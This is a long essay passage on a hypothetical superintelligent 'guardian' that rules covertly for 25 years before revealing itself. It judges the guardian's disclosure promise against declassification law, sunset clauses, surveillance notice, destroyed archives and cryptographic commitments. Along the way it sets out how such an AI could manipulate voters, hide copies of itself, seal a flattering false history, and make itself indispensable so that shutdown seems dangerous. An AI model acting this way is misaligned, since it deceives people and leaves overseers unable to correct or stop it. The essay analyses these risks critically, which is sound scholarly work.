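Congress separately requires the State Department to publish the documentary history of American foreign policy, a series called *Foreign Relations of the United States*, within 30 years of the events. The department's *Report to Congress on FRUS for 2025* describes the 30-year timeline as a continuing challenge and attributes this mainly to slow declassification reviews by other agencies. The first volume on the presidency of George H. W. Bush appeared in 2025, 36 years after Bush took office.

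Government records from 2001 reach the 25-year limit on December 31, 2026, so the rule will soon apply to records of the September 11 attacks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends priority release of two sets of documents held by the commission that investigated the attacks. One is a 7,000-word summary of what presidents had read about al-Qaeda in their daily intelligence briefings over the previous three years. The other is seventeen interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. The commission wanted these documents to be public. The Board's nine members, five chosen by the president and four by congressional leaders, can only recommend their release.

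Congress can go further and order a release by law. *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives an example from 2022, when Congress directed the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the attacks. The word "appropriately" leaves a good deal of discretion to the people who hold the secrets.

This is a poor record for a rule that is supposed to be automatic, but delays caused by a shortage of staff are fairly easy to detect. The Board can name a document, give its length, and complain to Congress about it every year. A defender of the guardian might argue that its private promise could hardly do worse, since a superintelligence has no backlog and could review 400 million pages within hours. But if the guardian let its own date slip, nobody would know to complain.

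### Britain and the Kennedy papers

In Britain, Parliament sets the timetable for opening government files. The Public Records Act of 1958 opened them after 50 years, an amendment in 1967 cut this to 30, and a law of 2010 cut it to 20. The move to 20 years began in 2013, and departments transferred two years' worth of files each year until they caught up. A department that wants to keep a file longer needs a minister's approval, and an independent advisory council examines the request. The exceptions are still broad, because the security and intelligence agencies have a general permission to retain records, and the National Archives can keep a transferred file closed if an exemption in the freedom of information law applies.

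Opening files ten years earlier makes it more likely that the people responsible for a decision can still explain it. A minister who took a decision at 45 is 65 when the files open under the 20-year rule, but would have been 95 under the original 50-year rule.

In 1992, a year after Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived suspicions of a conspiracy, the US Congress passed a law on the records of President Kennedy's assassination. It created a temporary board of five private citizens who could order agencies to release documents, and only the president could overrule them. The board finished its work in 1998. The law required all remaining records to be released in full by October 26, 2017, unless the president certified that release would cause an identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest.

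When the deadline came, President Trump released some of the remaining records and postponed the rest. He postponed them again in 2018, as did President Biden in 2021 and 2022. In January 2025 Trump ordered full release, and the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages that March, more than 61 years after the assassination. The outside board had worked fairly well, getting most of the collection released within a few years. But the president alone could move the fixed date, and nobody could effectively challenge his decision, so the deadline worked badly.

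The rushed 2025 release also disclosed too much, exposing the Social Security numbers of many living people. The guardian plans to reveal everything, and its records presumably contain private facts about nearly everyone alive. Somebody would have to decide what to leave out, and the guardian's promise doesn't cover that decision.

### The case for much shorter secrecy

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, in *Secrecy's End* (2021), argues that 25 years is the wrong starting point because most of the information should never have been classified. She cites a former head of the office that oversees classification, who thought more than half of classified information should not be. Michael Hayden, who ran both the CIA and the National Security Agency, once received a "Merry Christmas" email marked Top Secret.

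Her explanation is mostly about incentives. More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2019, and many of them routinely make quick decisions about classification. They are nearly always under pressure to classify, and to choose a higher level over a lower one. Courts don't correct this, since no court hearing a prosecution under the Espionage Act, the main law against revealing defence secrets, has asked whether a document deserved its marking.

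Hathaway thinks the usual trade-off between democracy and security is mostly illusory, because too much secrecy harms both. Officials protect important secrets less carefully when they also have millions of trivial ones to protect, agencies fail to share what they know, and decisions get worse because fewer people can criticise them. She decides against abolishing the classification system because she concludes that officials would still keep secrets, with fewer visible rules. She proposes far more automatic declassification, weaker criminal penalties, and better incentives for the officials who classify information.

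One of her examples shows why even a short delay can be too long. In 2017 the Pentagon classified figures on troops overseas that it had routinely published. A lawsuit forced their release in 2021, and they showed that the administration had not cut troop levels in Iraq until the very end of its term, despite its promises. By then the 2020 election, when the information mattered most, was over. The guardian's secret would last through at least six American presidential elections.

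The lopsided incentive applies to the guardian too, even though it isn't a tired official with a rubber stamp and has no colleagues to share information with or trivial secrets to distract it. If it reveals itself early, it risks a fight, and if it reveals itself late, the harm falls on people who don't know about it. Hathaway quotes a remark by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan about government files that fits the guardian better. Moynihan called secrecy the ultimate form of regulation because "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated."

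### Powers with an expiry date

Declassification makes past conduct public without ending the power that allowed it. A sunset clause ends that power unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, is the best-known example. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which allowed wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone and court orders for business records (section 215). In 2004, Congress had added another temporary power, to watch "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

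Congress renewed these three powers in 2010 and again in 2011. Most people didn't know that the government was using section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. A court had secretly approved this. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the collection but could not legally describe it. During the 2011 debate, he warned that people would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law.

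Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. The powers came up for renewal again in 2015, lapsed for a day, and returned in a law that banned bulk collection. Congress had earlier renewed the same provision almost unchanged, with the same kind of sunset clause, when the public didn't know how the government used it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a federal appeals court had also ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise the programme. But it suggests that an expiry date does little for voters who don't know how the government is using the power.

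All three powers finally lapsed in March 2020, after the House and the Senate failed to agree on a new version. Even then, the government could keep using them in investigations that began before the deadline.

### Section 702 in 2026

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. These could include messages exchanged with Americans. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government attributes more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information collected this way.

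The section was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026), and the two chambers settled for an extension to June 12. The House approved that extension by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

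On June 11 the House rejected another extension, to July 2, by 218 votes to 198. The section expired the next day, for the first time since its enactment, as *Spy law on track to lapse after Congress rejects extension* (McCarthy and Hill, 2026) had said it would.

The surveillance continued because the law let existing court orders run their course. A special intelligence court had approved the programme for a year in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that communications companies still had to cooperate and that the court could hold them in contempt if they refused. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group that wanted reforms, had made the same point before the deadline, partly to answer warnings that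 the country would lose intelligence.

After that date, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In early June, two senior Republican senators had already asked the administration to identify what intelligence it might lose and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. When a legislature lets a power expire, officials may still look for another legal basis for much the same work.

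The debate also took place without a key document, the court's March order. In a letter that Wyden read into the record on April 30, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to declassify the order within 15 days. The administration had apparently still not released it by June 22, ten days after the law expired.

By November 20, Congress had not renewed the section. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to pass a renewal before the newly elected Congress took over. Wyden and others opposed any such renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. Whatever the outcome, the deadline gave critics leverage they would not have had over a permanent law.

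### Whether sunsets end anything

A few surveillance laws are too small a sample to show how often expiry dates work in general, but the record elsewhere is also mixed. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, with an initial life of six months. Parliament kept renewing and replacing it under the same title for more than 25 years, until a permanent law took over in 2001.

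Canada's anti-terrorism law of 2001 allowed preventive arrest and compulsory questioning by a judge. Both powers lapsed in 2007 after the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The Conservative government that had proposed the extension brought them back in 2013, once it had a majority. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and they largely ended on schedule in 2022, by which time the worst of the emergency had visibly passed.

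A sunset clause can entrench a power in two ways. It makes the power easier to create, since legislators who would refuse a permanent law may accept one that lasts two years. By the time the power is due to expire, agencies have built their work around it, and anyone who votes to end it risks blame for the next attack. Congress made fourteen of the sixteen temporary provisions in the PATRIOT Act permanent less than five years after passing it.

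Both effects would be stronger for a hidden guardian. It could talk itself into ruling for only 25 years more easily than into ruling forever. By then, elections, markets and research would depend on its help in ways nobody else understood, and switching it off might be dangerous. It could truthfully cite this danger, which its own rule had created, as a reason to continue.

### Telling people they were watched

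The public learns something when a state declassifies a file or lets a law expire, but notice after surveillance goes to the individual whom officials watched. That notice is closer to what the guardian owes each person it steered.

American criminal law has required the government to disclose wiretaps after the fact since 1968. To tap a suspect's phone, the police need an order from a judge. Within 90 days after the tap ends, the judge has to ensure that the people named in the order receive a notice stating the dates and whether their conversations were intercepted. The judge can also notify others who were on the line. Prosecutors can ask for a postponement, but they have to show good cause. The legislature therefore sets the deadline, and a judge outside the police decides whether to extend it.

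Intelligence surveillance has a much weaker rule. The government has to notify someone only if it plans to use the evidence against them in a legal proceeding. In 2012, during a challenge to Section 702 surveillance, the government's lawyers assured the Supreme Court that defendants would learn if evidence against them came from it. The Court dismissed the case in February 2013, partly because the challengers could not prove that anyone had watched them. It then emerged that prosecutors had not been giving defendants even this limited notice. They first did so that October.

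The European Court of Human Rights has dealt for almost fifty years with the problem that people often can't prove they were subjected to a secret measure. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that allowed the state to open mail and tap phones without always telling the people affected. They couldn't show that they had been under surveillance, but the Court heard the case anyway, reasoning that a measure could otherwise escape challenge because it was secret.

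The Court still ruled against the lawyers. It accepted that the danger behind a surveillance operation may last for years or decades after the operation stops, and that telling every target might defeat the operation's purpose or reveal how the services work. But it relied on the law's other safeguards. Germany's constitutional court had already required the authorities to notify targets once doing so could no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance, and a commission independent of the security services supervised the system.

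*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) concerned a system without such safeguards. Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, complained that Russian law made phone companies install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. The law never required the authorities to tell people that their calls had been intercepted. People could generally find out only if prosecutors used an interception against them or somebody leaked it, and remedies were open only to those who already had some proof. The Court found a violation of the right to private life. It has accepted systems without notice, including Britain's, when anyone who merely suspects surveillance can complain to an independent tribunal.

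*Klass* is the guardian's best legal precedent, because it allows a state to delay notice for decades and sometimes to withhold it permanently. But the German authorities could do so because others were overseeing them in the meantime. The guardian's subjects are closer to Zakharov's position and in one respect worse off, since he knew from published regulations that the equipment existed.

People also have to understand the notice they receive. In *The right to know*, Torralbo Muñoz compares European and American rules on surveillance in public places and finds a gap between formally notifying people and helping them understand what the surveillance implies, especially where it uses AI. People who see too many notices stop paying attention. A guardian could send every adult a truthful letter in year 25 listing each of its interventions in their life, and most of them might not understand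 what it means.

### What the guardian's timetable lacks

At their best, these arrangements share three features: officials publish the rule before they use it, someone other than the keeper of the secret helps make it, and someone outside can enforce it. The American declassification order is the weakest of them on the last two points, because presidents write the rules for their own branch of government and also decide the final appeal.

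A president may set a 25-year limit for the executive's own secrets, extend it on appeal and answer to no court under the order. A defender of the guardian could ask why a superintelligence may not do the same. One reason is that voters can replace the president, and a successor can rewrite the order. Congress can also step in, as it did for the Kennedy records. And the president's order is public, so a historian can point out in year 26 that a file is late.

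The guardian's disclosure timetable isn't public, and it would be hard to publish without prompting people to search for a guardian. States manage second-order publicity better, since they publish their rules of secrecy and still keep most of their secrets.

The guardian also sets the timetable alone. It chose 25 years by estimating how long the danger would last, and it may well estimate this better than any committee could. But the danger is that people will fight it, so it is judging when its own opponents will have become harmless. If it were slightly too cautious, or too attached to its work, each new estimate would come out a few years later than the last. The American deadline for old records moved from 2000 to 2006 in this way, without anyone needing to act in bad faith.

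Enforcement is the hardest to supply. Courts, boards and legislatures can force states to disclose some secrets, but leaks expose a surprising number. *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (Fenster, 2014) argues that governments can't control their information nearly as well as their critics or defenders suppose, because they depend on large organisations in which people talk, make mistakes and disagree with what they are doing. Even the deepest secrets tend to come out eventually. The Bush administration went to extraordinary lengths to hide a warrantless domestic surveillance programme, but the public learned of it after about three years.

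Governments that plan to keep a secret for 25 years know that a leak may force them to explain it after three. A guardian has no staff who might have a crisis of conscience or send a document to a newspaper, so it can set its disclosure timetable without allowing for that risk.

The guardian might try to bind itself with a time-lock puzzle. Cryptographers designed these puzzles to encrypt a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a very long chain of calculations. Each step depends on the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help much. The guardian could publish its encrypted record in year one, with a puzzle designed to take until year 25 to solve. Others could then read the record even if the guardian had changed its mind.

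Such puzzles are hard to time, though. Researchers at MIT set one in 1999 that they expected to take about 35 years, and a programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to know the file is worth opening, and the guardian, which can influence what reaches whom, could make sure that nobody does. The puzzle would hold the guardian to its date only if the guardian had no power over the people meant to solve it.

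The guardian would do better to give the sealed record to a few people it couldn't easily control, with instructions to publish it on the agreed date. They might publish it early, which is the guardian's reason for telling nobody, but its promise to disclose is enforceable only if they can publish without its consent.

### The AI Nanny's 200 years

Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years. Its human designers would set the date, and the machine would have a strong inhibition against changing the goals they gave it. It would also have to stay open to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misinterpreting those goals.

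As a sunset clause, this is stricter than anything in the PATRIOT Act because it can't be renewed, even for six weeks. It also lasts much longer. Britain's temporary terrorism law was first passed for six months, and Congress had to renew Section 702 every few years. Probably nobody alive when the Nanny took charge would see it step down. They would have to rely on its inhibition against defying a strong majority, and the Nanny itself would judge what the majority would have opposed.

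The Nanny does better than the guardian on publicity, since people could read its mandate before anyone built it. It might also do better on authorship if its designers answered to a legislature or an international body, though Goertzel's expiry date alone doesn't guarantee that. It does hardly any better on enforcement, because the limit exists inside the machine. If the designers had made a mistake, people in year 200 would have no way to make the Nanny leave, and they would face a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots.

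When a surveillance power expires, it returns to the legislature, which can decide whether anyone should have it. The Nanny would instead pass control to a more intelligent AI, so its deadline would end its own rule without returning power to the people it ruled. Even if humanity had worked out what it wanted by then, the deadline wouldn't determine whether the next AI would have to follow those wishes.

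## What accountability after the revelation requires

Suppose the guardian reveals itself in year 25 as planned, publishes everything it did and offers to take questions. Whether that makes it accountable depends on who asks the questions and what they can do if they dislike the answers.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single person. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

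Under this definition, lateness doesn't count against the guardian, because accountability always comes after the fact, while asking people beforehand is consultation. Expecting to be held accountable can still improve conduct earlier, since a minister who expects hard questions in a few months tends to be more careful now. If the guardian expects a hard hearing in year 25, people in year three may benefit from that expectation without knowing that the hearing will take place.

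Accountability requires more than publishing the record. Bovens separates it from transparency, which gives a forum information but doesn't oblige any particular body to examine it. His definition also requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined career, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, often can't punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can.

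### A right to an explanation later

The best philosophical case for disclosure after the fact appeals to a "right of assessment", which two political philosophers proposed in 2024. They argue that to enjoy any right, a person must be free from arbitrary interference with whatever the right protects, and must be able to know that she is. If officials hide the fact that a piece of land is polluted, they wrong a woman who lives there, even if she is free to live there and never falls ill, because she couldn't decide for herself whether to take the risk.

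Taken strictly, the second condition would mean that every secret investigation by the police violates rights. The philosophers therefore revise it for states that must keep some secrets. Under the revised condition, either a person can know that she is free from arbitrary interference, or someone must tell her which constraints limit her right and why. The right of assessment is her claim to that explanation.

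The right to an account is a second-order right, which means it concerns the limits on other rights, such as free speech or free movement. A government may restrict someone's liberty because she threatens other people's rights, or because an equal restriction on everyone protects liberty overall. When it restricts liberty for either reason, it owes an account of the circumstances. One example is John Graham, a former American official who was put on the no-fly list with no charge and no explanation, and so had no way to judge whether the restriction was justified.

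The government may have good reasons to delay an explanation, such as a long undercover operation against a crime syndicate. On this view, people keep their right to the explanation however good those reasons are. The guardian's promise to reveal everything in year 25 looks like an attempt to honour that right.

The philosophers agree with the obvious objection that an explanation doesn't compensate anyone for lost freedom, and they doubt that anything could compensate the men whom the United States has held at Guantánamo Bay without trial. They answer that an explanation can still show that an interference was arbitrary and who was to blame for it. It also matters to everyone else under the same laws, who need to know whether the government will follow the rules when it interferes with them. This is a good answer for a government that will go on governing but a weaker one for a guardian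 that intends to step down, although people would still want to know when another machine might rule covertly.

The argument supports the guardian less than it first appears to. The revision changes only the condition about knowledge and keeps the ban on arbitrary interference. If the guardian's meddling in the election of year three was arbitrary, an honest account of it 22 years later doesn't make it less arbitrary. The argument works best for surveillance, where officials listen in but leave their target's choices alone. Its proponents treat manipulation as a different kind of interference, because it leads people to adopt aims they wouldn't otherwise have. The guardian manipulated voters by choosing which stories reached them.

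It is also unclear whether people can hold such a claim without knowing there is anything to claim. In one sense they plainly can. A woman whose uncle left her a house has a right to it before she hears about the will, and a patient has a claim against the surgeon who left a swab inside him even if he doesn't know it is there. In many legal systems, the time limit for injury claims like his doesn't start until the victim could reasonably have found out.

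But the heir has a solicitor looking for her, and another doctor can X-ray the patient. Under the guardian, only the party that owes the explanation knows about the claim. The right's proponents say it is violated when someone deliberately withholds information despite a person's efforts to get it, but a deep secret keeps people from trying. They concede that victims of systematic secrecy may learn of it too late to demand justice, which is partly why they defend whistleblowers as a last resort. People in year three therefore have a right to an explanation but can't use it until the guardian decides to honour it.

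### A record that people can trust

An inquiry in year 25 would have to start from the guardian's own record, which the guardian could have ruined, as officials with far less control over their files have done.

From 1953 to 1964 the CIA ran MKUltra, a programme of research on drugs, hypnosis and other ways of controlling behaviour, in which it gave LSD to people who didn't know they were taking it. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the agency's director, Richard Helms, and the programme's longtime chief, Sidney Gottlieb, destroyed most of the original records in 1973. Gottlieb's secretary destroyed about a drawerful of his papers that June, on his orders, shortly before he retired, according to an internal CIA memo. Some other material had gone to the archives, but the agency could find neither the material nor any record of its destruction.

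When the Senate investigated MKUltra in 1975, it had little evidence. In 1977, a CIA employee answering freedom of information requests found seven boxes of the programme's papers. The purge had missed them because a budget section had sent them to a records centre in 1970, contrary to normal practice, as the new director explained in *Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner Director of Central Intelligence* (1977). The papers were mostly vouchers and approvals for spending. They identified 185 researchers and 80 institutions, but none of the people the researchers had drugged without their knowledge.

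Even the full archive would have had large gaps, because officials never wrote down the most incriminating part. Turner quoted a 1963 internal inspection, which found that the practice was "to maintain no records of the planning and approval of test programs."

Britain did something similar on a larger scale as its colonies became independent. A Colonial Office telegram of May 1961 told officials not to hand over papers that might embarrass the British government, its police or its informers, or that ministers in the new governments might use "unethically". *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (Hurst, 2025) reports that officials burned files in India and Malaya and sank others in Lake Victoria. They shipped thousands more to Britain. *Dirty Documents and Illegible Signatures* (Hebert, 2024) found limited evidence that they also altered some of the files they left behind. An altered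 file does more damage than a missing one, because a historian who finds a gap knows to be careful.

The shipped files came to light because elderly Kenyans sued Britain over torture during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. The diplomat Anthony Cary then investigated why the Foreign Office had not produced them earlier. His report, *The Migrated Archives* (2011), shows how a cautious answer became more certain each time it was repeated. In 2006 a records officer told colleagues that "as far as we can see" all the papers had gone to the National Archives. The Foreign Office's letter to the Kenyans' lawyers changed this to "our records indicate", and a few months later the government's solicitors stated it as fact. All this time, about 1,500 Kenyan files were in the Foreign Office's store at Hanslope Park.

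Cary concluded that the staff who gave these answers had not meant to hide anything. Over the years most of them had come to believe the files were dull and impossible to search, while a few half-knew better and treated them as "a sort of guilty secret". In 2007 officials discussed destroying the whole collection. Staff finally recognised the files from a historian's witness statement, which quoted the number of boxes from an old official chronology.

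*The Migrated Archives* put the total for all the colonies at around 8,800 files. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the released collection, *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, now lists 19,957 files and volumes. Nobody can say what share of the original this is. A historian writing for History Workshop complained that the government had not published the lists of what officials destroyed. The historian also found it incredible that Hanslope Park held no sensitive files from British Guiana, where British troops had overthrown an elected government in 1953. The released collection does include material from British Guiana.

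The guardian wouldn't lose its files or forget what they contained, so it would avoid the confusion that explains much of the British case. It could still omit records deliberately. In both cases, outsiders learned more than the record-keepers intended because a clerk had made an extra copy or an inventory, but a guardian that works alone would have no clerk to do this.

### Sealing the record in advance

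Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The guardian takes its record for one month, adds a long random number and computes a short string of characters from the two. It publishes only the string. Nobody can work out the record from the string, a property cryptographers call hiding. In year 25 the guardian releases the record and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the guardian has changed even one character of the record, the strings won't match, so it can't swap the contents later. Cryptographers call this property binding.

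Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for American surveillance orders. Judges seal these orders so that suspects don't find out about them, and then often forget to unseal them, so temporary secrets become permanent. In the proposed system, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger whose entries nobody can edit or delete. She also posts the date the seal expires, so that anyone can ask for the order after that date.

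The police then post a cryptographic commitment to the request they send to a phone or internet company, and the company posts one to the data it hands over. Each adds a zero-knowledge argument, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The police can thus prove that their request matches a judge's order without revealing what either says. Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, had earlier proposed similar tools for courts that apply secret law.

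The guardian could publish commitments without revealing itself, because one more string of random-looking characters on the internet would not attract attention. It could also commit to each entry of its record separately. In year 25 it could then withhold a person's medical history but leave the string for that entry public, so that people could at least count the withheld entries.

The superintelligence would have to choose the right kind of seal. For very sensitive material, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that hide their contents even from a snooper with unlimited computing power, and give the Pedersen commitment as an example. To seal a number *m*, one picks a random number *r* and publishes *c* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical system. For every other message *m′* there is some *r′* that gives the same *c*, so *c*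 can't reveal which message was sealed.

For the same reason, an author who could find *r′* could open the envelope and produce a different letter. To find it, she would need the number *x* for which *h* = *g*^*x*, since *r′* = *r* + (*m* − *m′*)/*x*. Computing *x* is far beyond ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough, but it might not be beyond a superintelligence. The surveillance design assumes that everyone involved has limited computing power.

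No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Courts worry most about snoopers, so perfect hiding suits them. People judging a superintelligence should instead want perfect binding and accept hiding that depends on their own inability to break it.

A perfectly binding commitment shows that the guardian hasn't changed what it sealed, but not that it sealed everything. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches what happened. Their system relies on the parties watching one another. For example, a company that receives a different request from the one on the ledger can report it to the judge. If the police and the company conspire to post nothing, the cryptography can't detect the omission, so a judge has to notice it when the evidence reaches court. In the running case, the guardian fills the roles of police, company and judge.

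The guardian could also cheat by sealing both an honest history and a flattering one every month, then opening only the flattering one. People would notice this on the courts' ledger, because a known court or agency signs every string and the unopened ones would stand out. They wouldn't notice it among the internet's anonymous strings, because nobody knows which of those are the guardian's.

The best way to check whether the guardian's disclosure is complete is to compare it with records that others kept for their own purposes, such as stock exchanges' logs of trades and electricity companies' logs of demand. The guardian could have tampered with these too, but it would have had to make thousands of separate archives agree with one another. Investigators might sensibly begin with financial records, since those survived the purge of the MKUltra files.

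### Questioning a cleverer witness

Somebody then has to read the record and question the guardian that wrote it. Bovens lists the forums that officials usually face, including parliaments, courts, auditors, professional bodies and groups of citizens. They apply different standards, so a court might condemn a guardian that had impressed the auditors. These forums would find it easier than usual to establish who was responsible for a decision. In large organisations a decision passes through so many hands that outsiders struggle to do this, but the guardian took all its decisions itself, even if thousands of people unknowingly carried them out.

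The larger difficulty is that the guardian knows far more than its judges. American courts face a mild version of this problem. Sagar points out that they can examine classified documents and decide whether the public may see them, but they very seldom overrule the government. In a 1985 case the Supreme Court held that the CIA's director deserved great deference because he was familiar with "the whole picture", as judges are not. A forum that reasoned this way would have to defer to the guardian about everything.

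Claims about what the guardian did are the easiest to check. If it admits that it moved a currency market in year nine, investigators can compare the admission with the trading logs. Its reasons are harder to verify, although notes that it sealed at the time would be better evidence than an explanation composed later. Claims about what would have happened otherwise are the hardest to check. The guardian's main defence will be that it prevented a nuclear war, but archives can't show directly that the war would otherwise have happened. The guardian may sincerely believe that it would have, and be wrong.

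The forum could test the guardian's judgment indirectly. Suppose that over the years the guardian also sealed forecasts of events that it decided to leave alone. If it gave 200 such events a 90 percent chance and about 180 of them happened, the forum would have some reason to take its forecast of the war seriously. (The forecasts would have to be a full set, though, since anyone can look prophetic by opening only the right envelopes. Wars are also rare enough that success with other predictions might not carry over.)

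Other AI systems could help with the reading if people could find any that the guardian had not influenced, but it has spent 25 years deciding which research projects succeed. Questioning copies of the guardian separately would probably achieve little, because the copies would reason alike and would have had decades to prepare.

If only a small panel of experts could follow the answers, the public would have to take the panel's word. Sagar raises the same doubt about official inquiries that rely on privileged access to secret evidence. The inquiries may be honest, but citizens have no good way to tell.

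### Consequences that the guardian can't refuse

Holding secret-keepers to account once the danger has passed is an old idea. Sagar traces it to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that publicity does temporary harm but has permanent benefits. The great advantage of judging secret-keepers afterwards is that it can be done in public. A committee that reviews secrets behind closed doors might collude with the government if the same party controls both, or use what it learns for its own ends if a rival party controls it. Sagar concludes that such committees only move the danger of abuse elsewhere.

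Waiting gives officials time to shred the evidence, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Public anger may also fade before an inquiry finishes. Replacing the people in charge helps, but their successors can choose to release only what suits them. Sagar's example is an order by President George W. Bush that let a sitting president withhold earlier presidents' papers. It came shortly before the release of Reagan's papers, which historians expected to clarify the role of Bush's father in Iran-Contra.

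The guardian's archive would be far more tempting than Reagan's papers because it would contain damaging facts about almost everyone in public life. A government that took charge of it in year 25 could publish the pages about its opponents and withhold the rest. So even if the guardian gave up all its power on the day of the revelation, somebody would have to police whoever inherited its files. It would probably be safest to give full copies to several institutions that distrust one another, though everyone would lose some privacy.

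It is less clear how people could punish the guardian itself. A superintelligence that trades on the markets could quickly earn back any fine, and it may not mind disgrace. People could disconnect it from the systems it used, divide its functions among weaker machines, change its goals or shut it down. These are serious consequences if people can impose them against the guardian's will, but if it could refuse, a vote to shut it down is closer to a request, even if it complies.

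Human rulers depend on other people to stay in power, even if they submit to punishment more or less voluntarily. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would need soldiers, clerks and broadcasters to cooperate, and many of them wouldn't. Removal is therefore a real possibility even when the president leaves willingly. The guardian needs nobody's cooperation, so only its own good character would make it accept a verdict against it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that people who depend on a master's good will are not free even if the master never interferes with them. Much the same is true of judges whose sentence depends on the defendant's good will.

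The guardian could disarm before the hearing by handing over control of its computers, listing every copy of itself and submitting to monitoring while people deliberated. It would then face a real possibility of consequences, as Bovens requires, however the forum ruled. But while engineers can confirm that the listed copies have stopped running, they can't confirm that the list is complete, and one hidden copy would be enough to undo any penalty the forum imposed.

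The judges would also have their own interests. Sagar notes that voters often can't punish a politician without putting the other party in power, so they let the offence pass. In year 25 people might find the guardian guilty and still keep it, because by then they would depend on its help.

### Who is left to judge

Even a perfect hearing would come too late for many of the people whose lives the guardian steered. Suppose, for simplicity, that ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, that everyone dies at 80, and that adulthood begins at 18. After a delay of 25 years, everyone who was over 55 at the start has died, which is 40 percent of the original adults (25/62). Everyone under 25, or 31 percent of the population (25/80), was born during the hidden rule.

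| | 10-year delay | 25-year delay | 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at the start who have died | 16% | 40% | 81% |
| People at the revelation who were born under hidden rule | 13% | 31% | 63% |
| Adults at the revelation who were born under hidden rule | 0% | 11% | 52% |

After 25 years, people who were already adults when the guardian took over still make up 60 percent of the electorate. They can compare life before and after the takeover, as far as people remember politics from that long ago. After 50 years they make up only 19 percent, all of them over 68, and most voters have never lived under anything else. Doubling the delay, which only the guardian can see, therefore removes most of the voters who could make that comparison.

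In real populations, some people die young. In a fast-growing country, the young also outnumber the old, so a smaller share of the original adults would die before the revelation and a larger share of the public would have been born under the guardian. Neither complication changes the general picture much.

These figures are a problem for the claim that secrecy can delay the right of assessment but never cancel it. If a woman who was 60 when the guardian arrived dies in year 20 without an explanation, the delay has cancelled her right. Her children can read the record on her behalf, but the right was supposed to protect her ability to make her own choices, and she can no longer make any. If the right is as firm as its proponents believe, it limits how long disclosure may be delayed, and 25 years already exceeds that limit for two adults in five.

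The dead would also include many of those with the strongest complaints, such as the victims of any disasters the guardian allowed in order to stay hidden. When the Senate investigated MKUltra in 1975, almost everyone connected with the parts that interested it had left the CIA, according to Turner, and few people still there knew the details. The guardian, however, doesn't age and would remember everything in year 25, while its surviving accusers would be trying to recall how they had voted in their thirties.

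Legislatures that ratify an emergency act usually do so within months, while nearly everyone it affected is still alive. The Kenyans who sued Britain waited about half a century. In 2013 the British government expressed regret and agreed to pay nearly £20 million to 5,228 of them. Some 40,000 others brought a second case, which the High Court dismissed in 2018, largely because too much time had passed for a fair trial.

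## Whether later approval can justify an earlier act

Two in five of the adults the guardian first ruled will be dead by year 25, but the rest may well thank it. Suppose 80 percent of them vote to approve, without pressure and after reading an accurate record. Suppose too that the guardian has not shaped their opinions, a generous assumption after 25 years of its rule. Timing is still a problem, because the vote comes 22 years after the guardian interfered in the election of year three.

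Approval can mean several things. Suppose a woman comes home to find that her neighbour has broken down her door because he smelled gas. She might tell him that he did the right thing, which is some evidence that he did. She might say she won't hold it against him, which excuses him. She might tell him to treat it as if she had asked him to do it, which is an attempt to authorise the break-in after the fact. Or she might just say she is glad.

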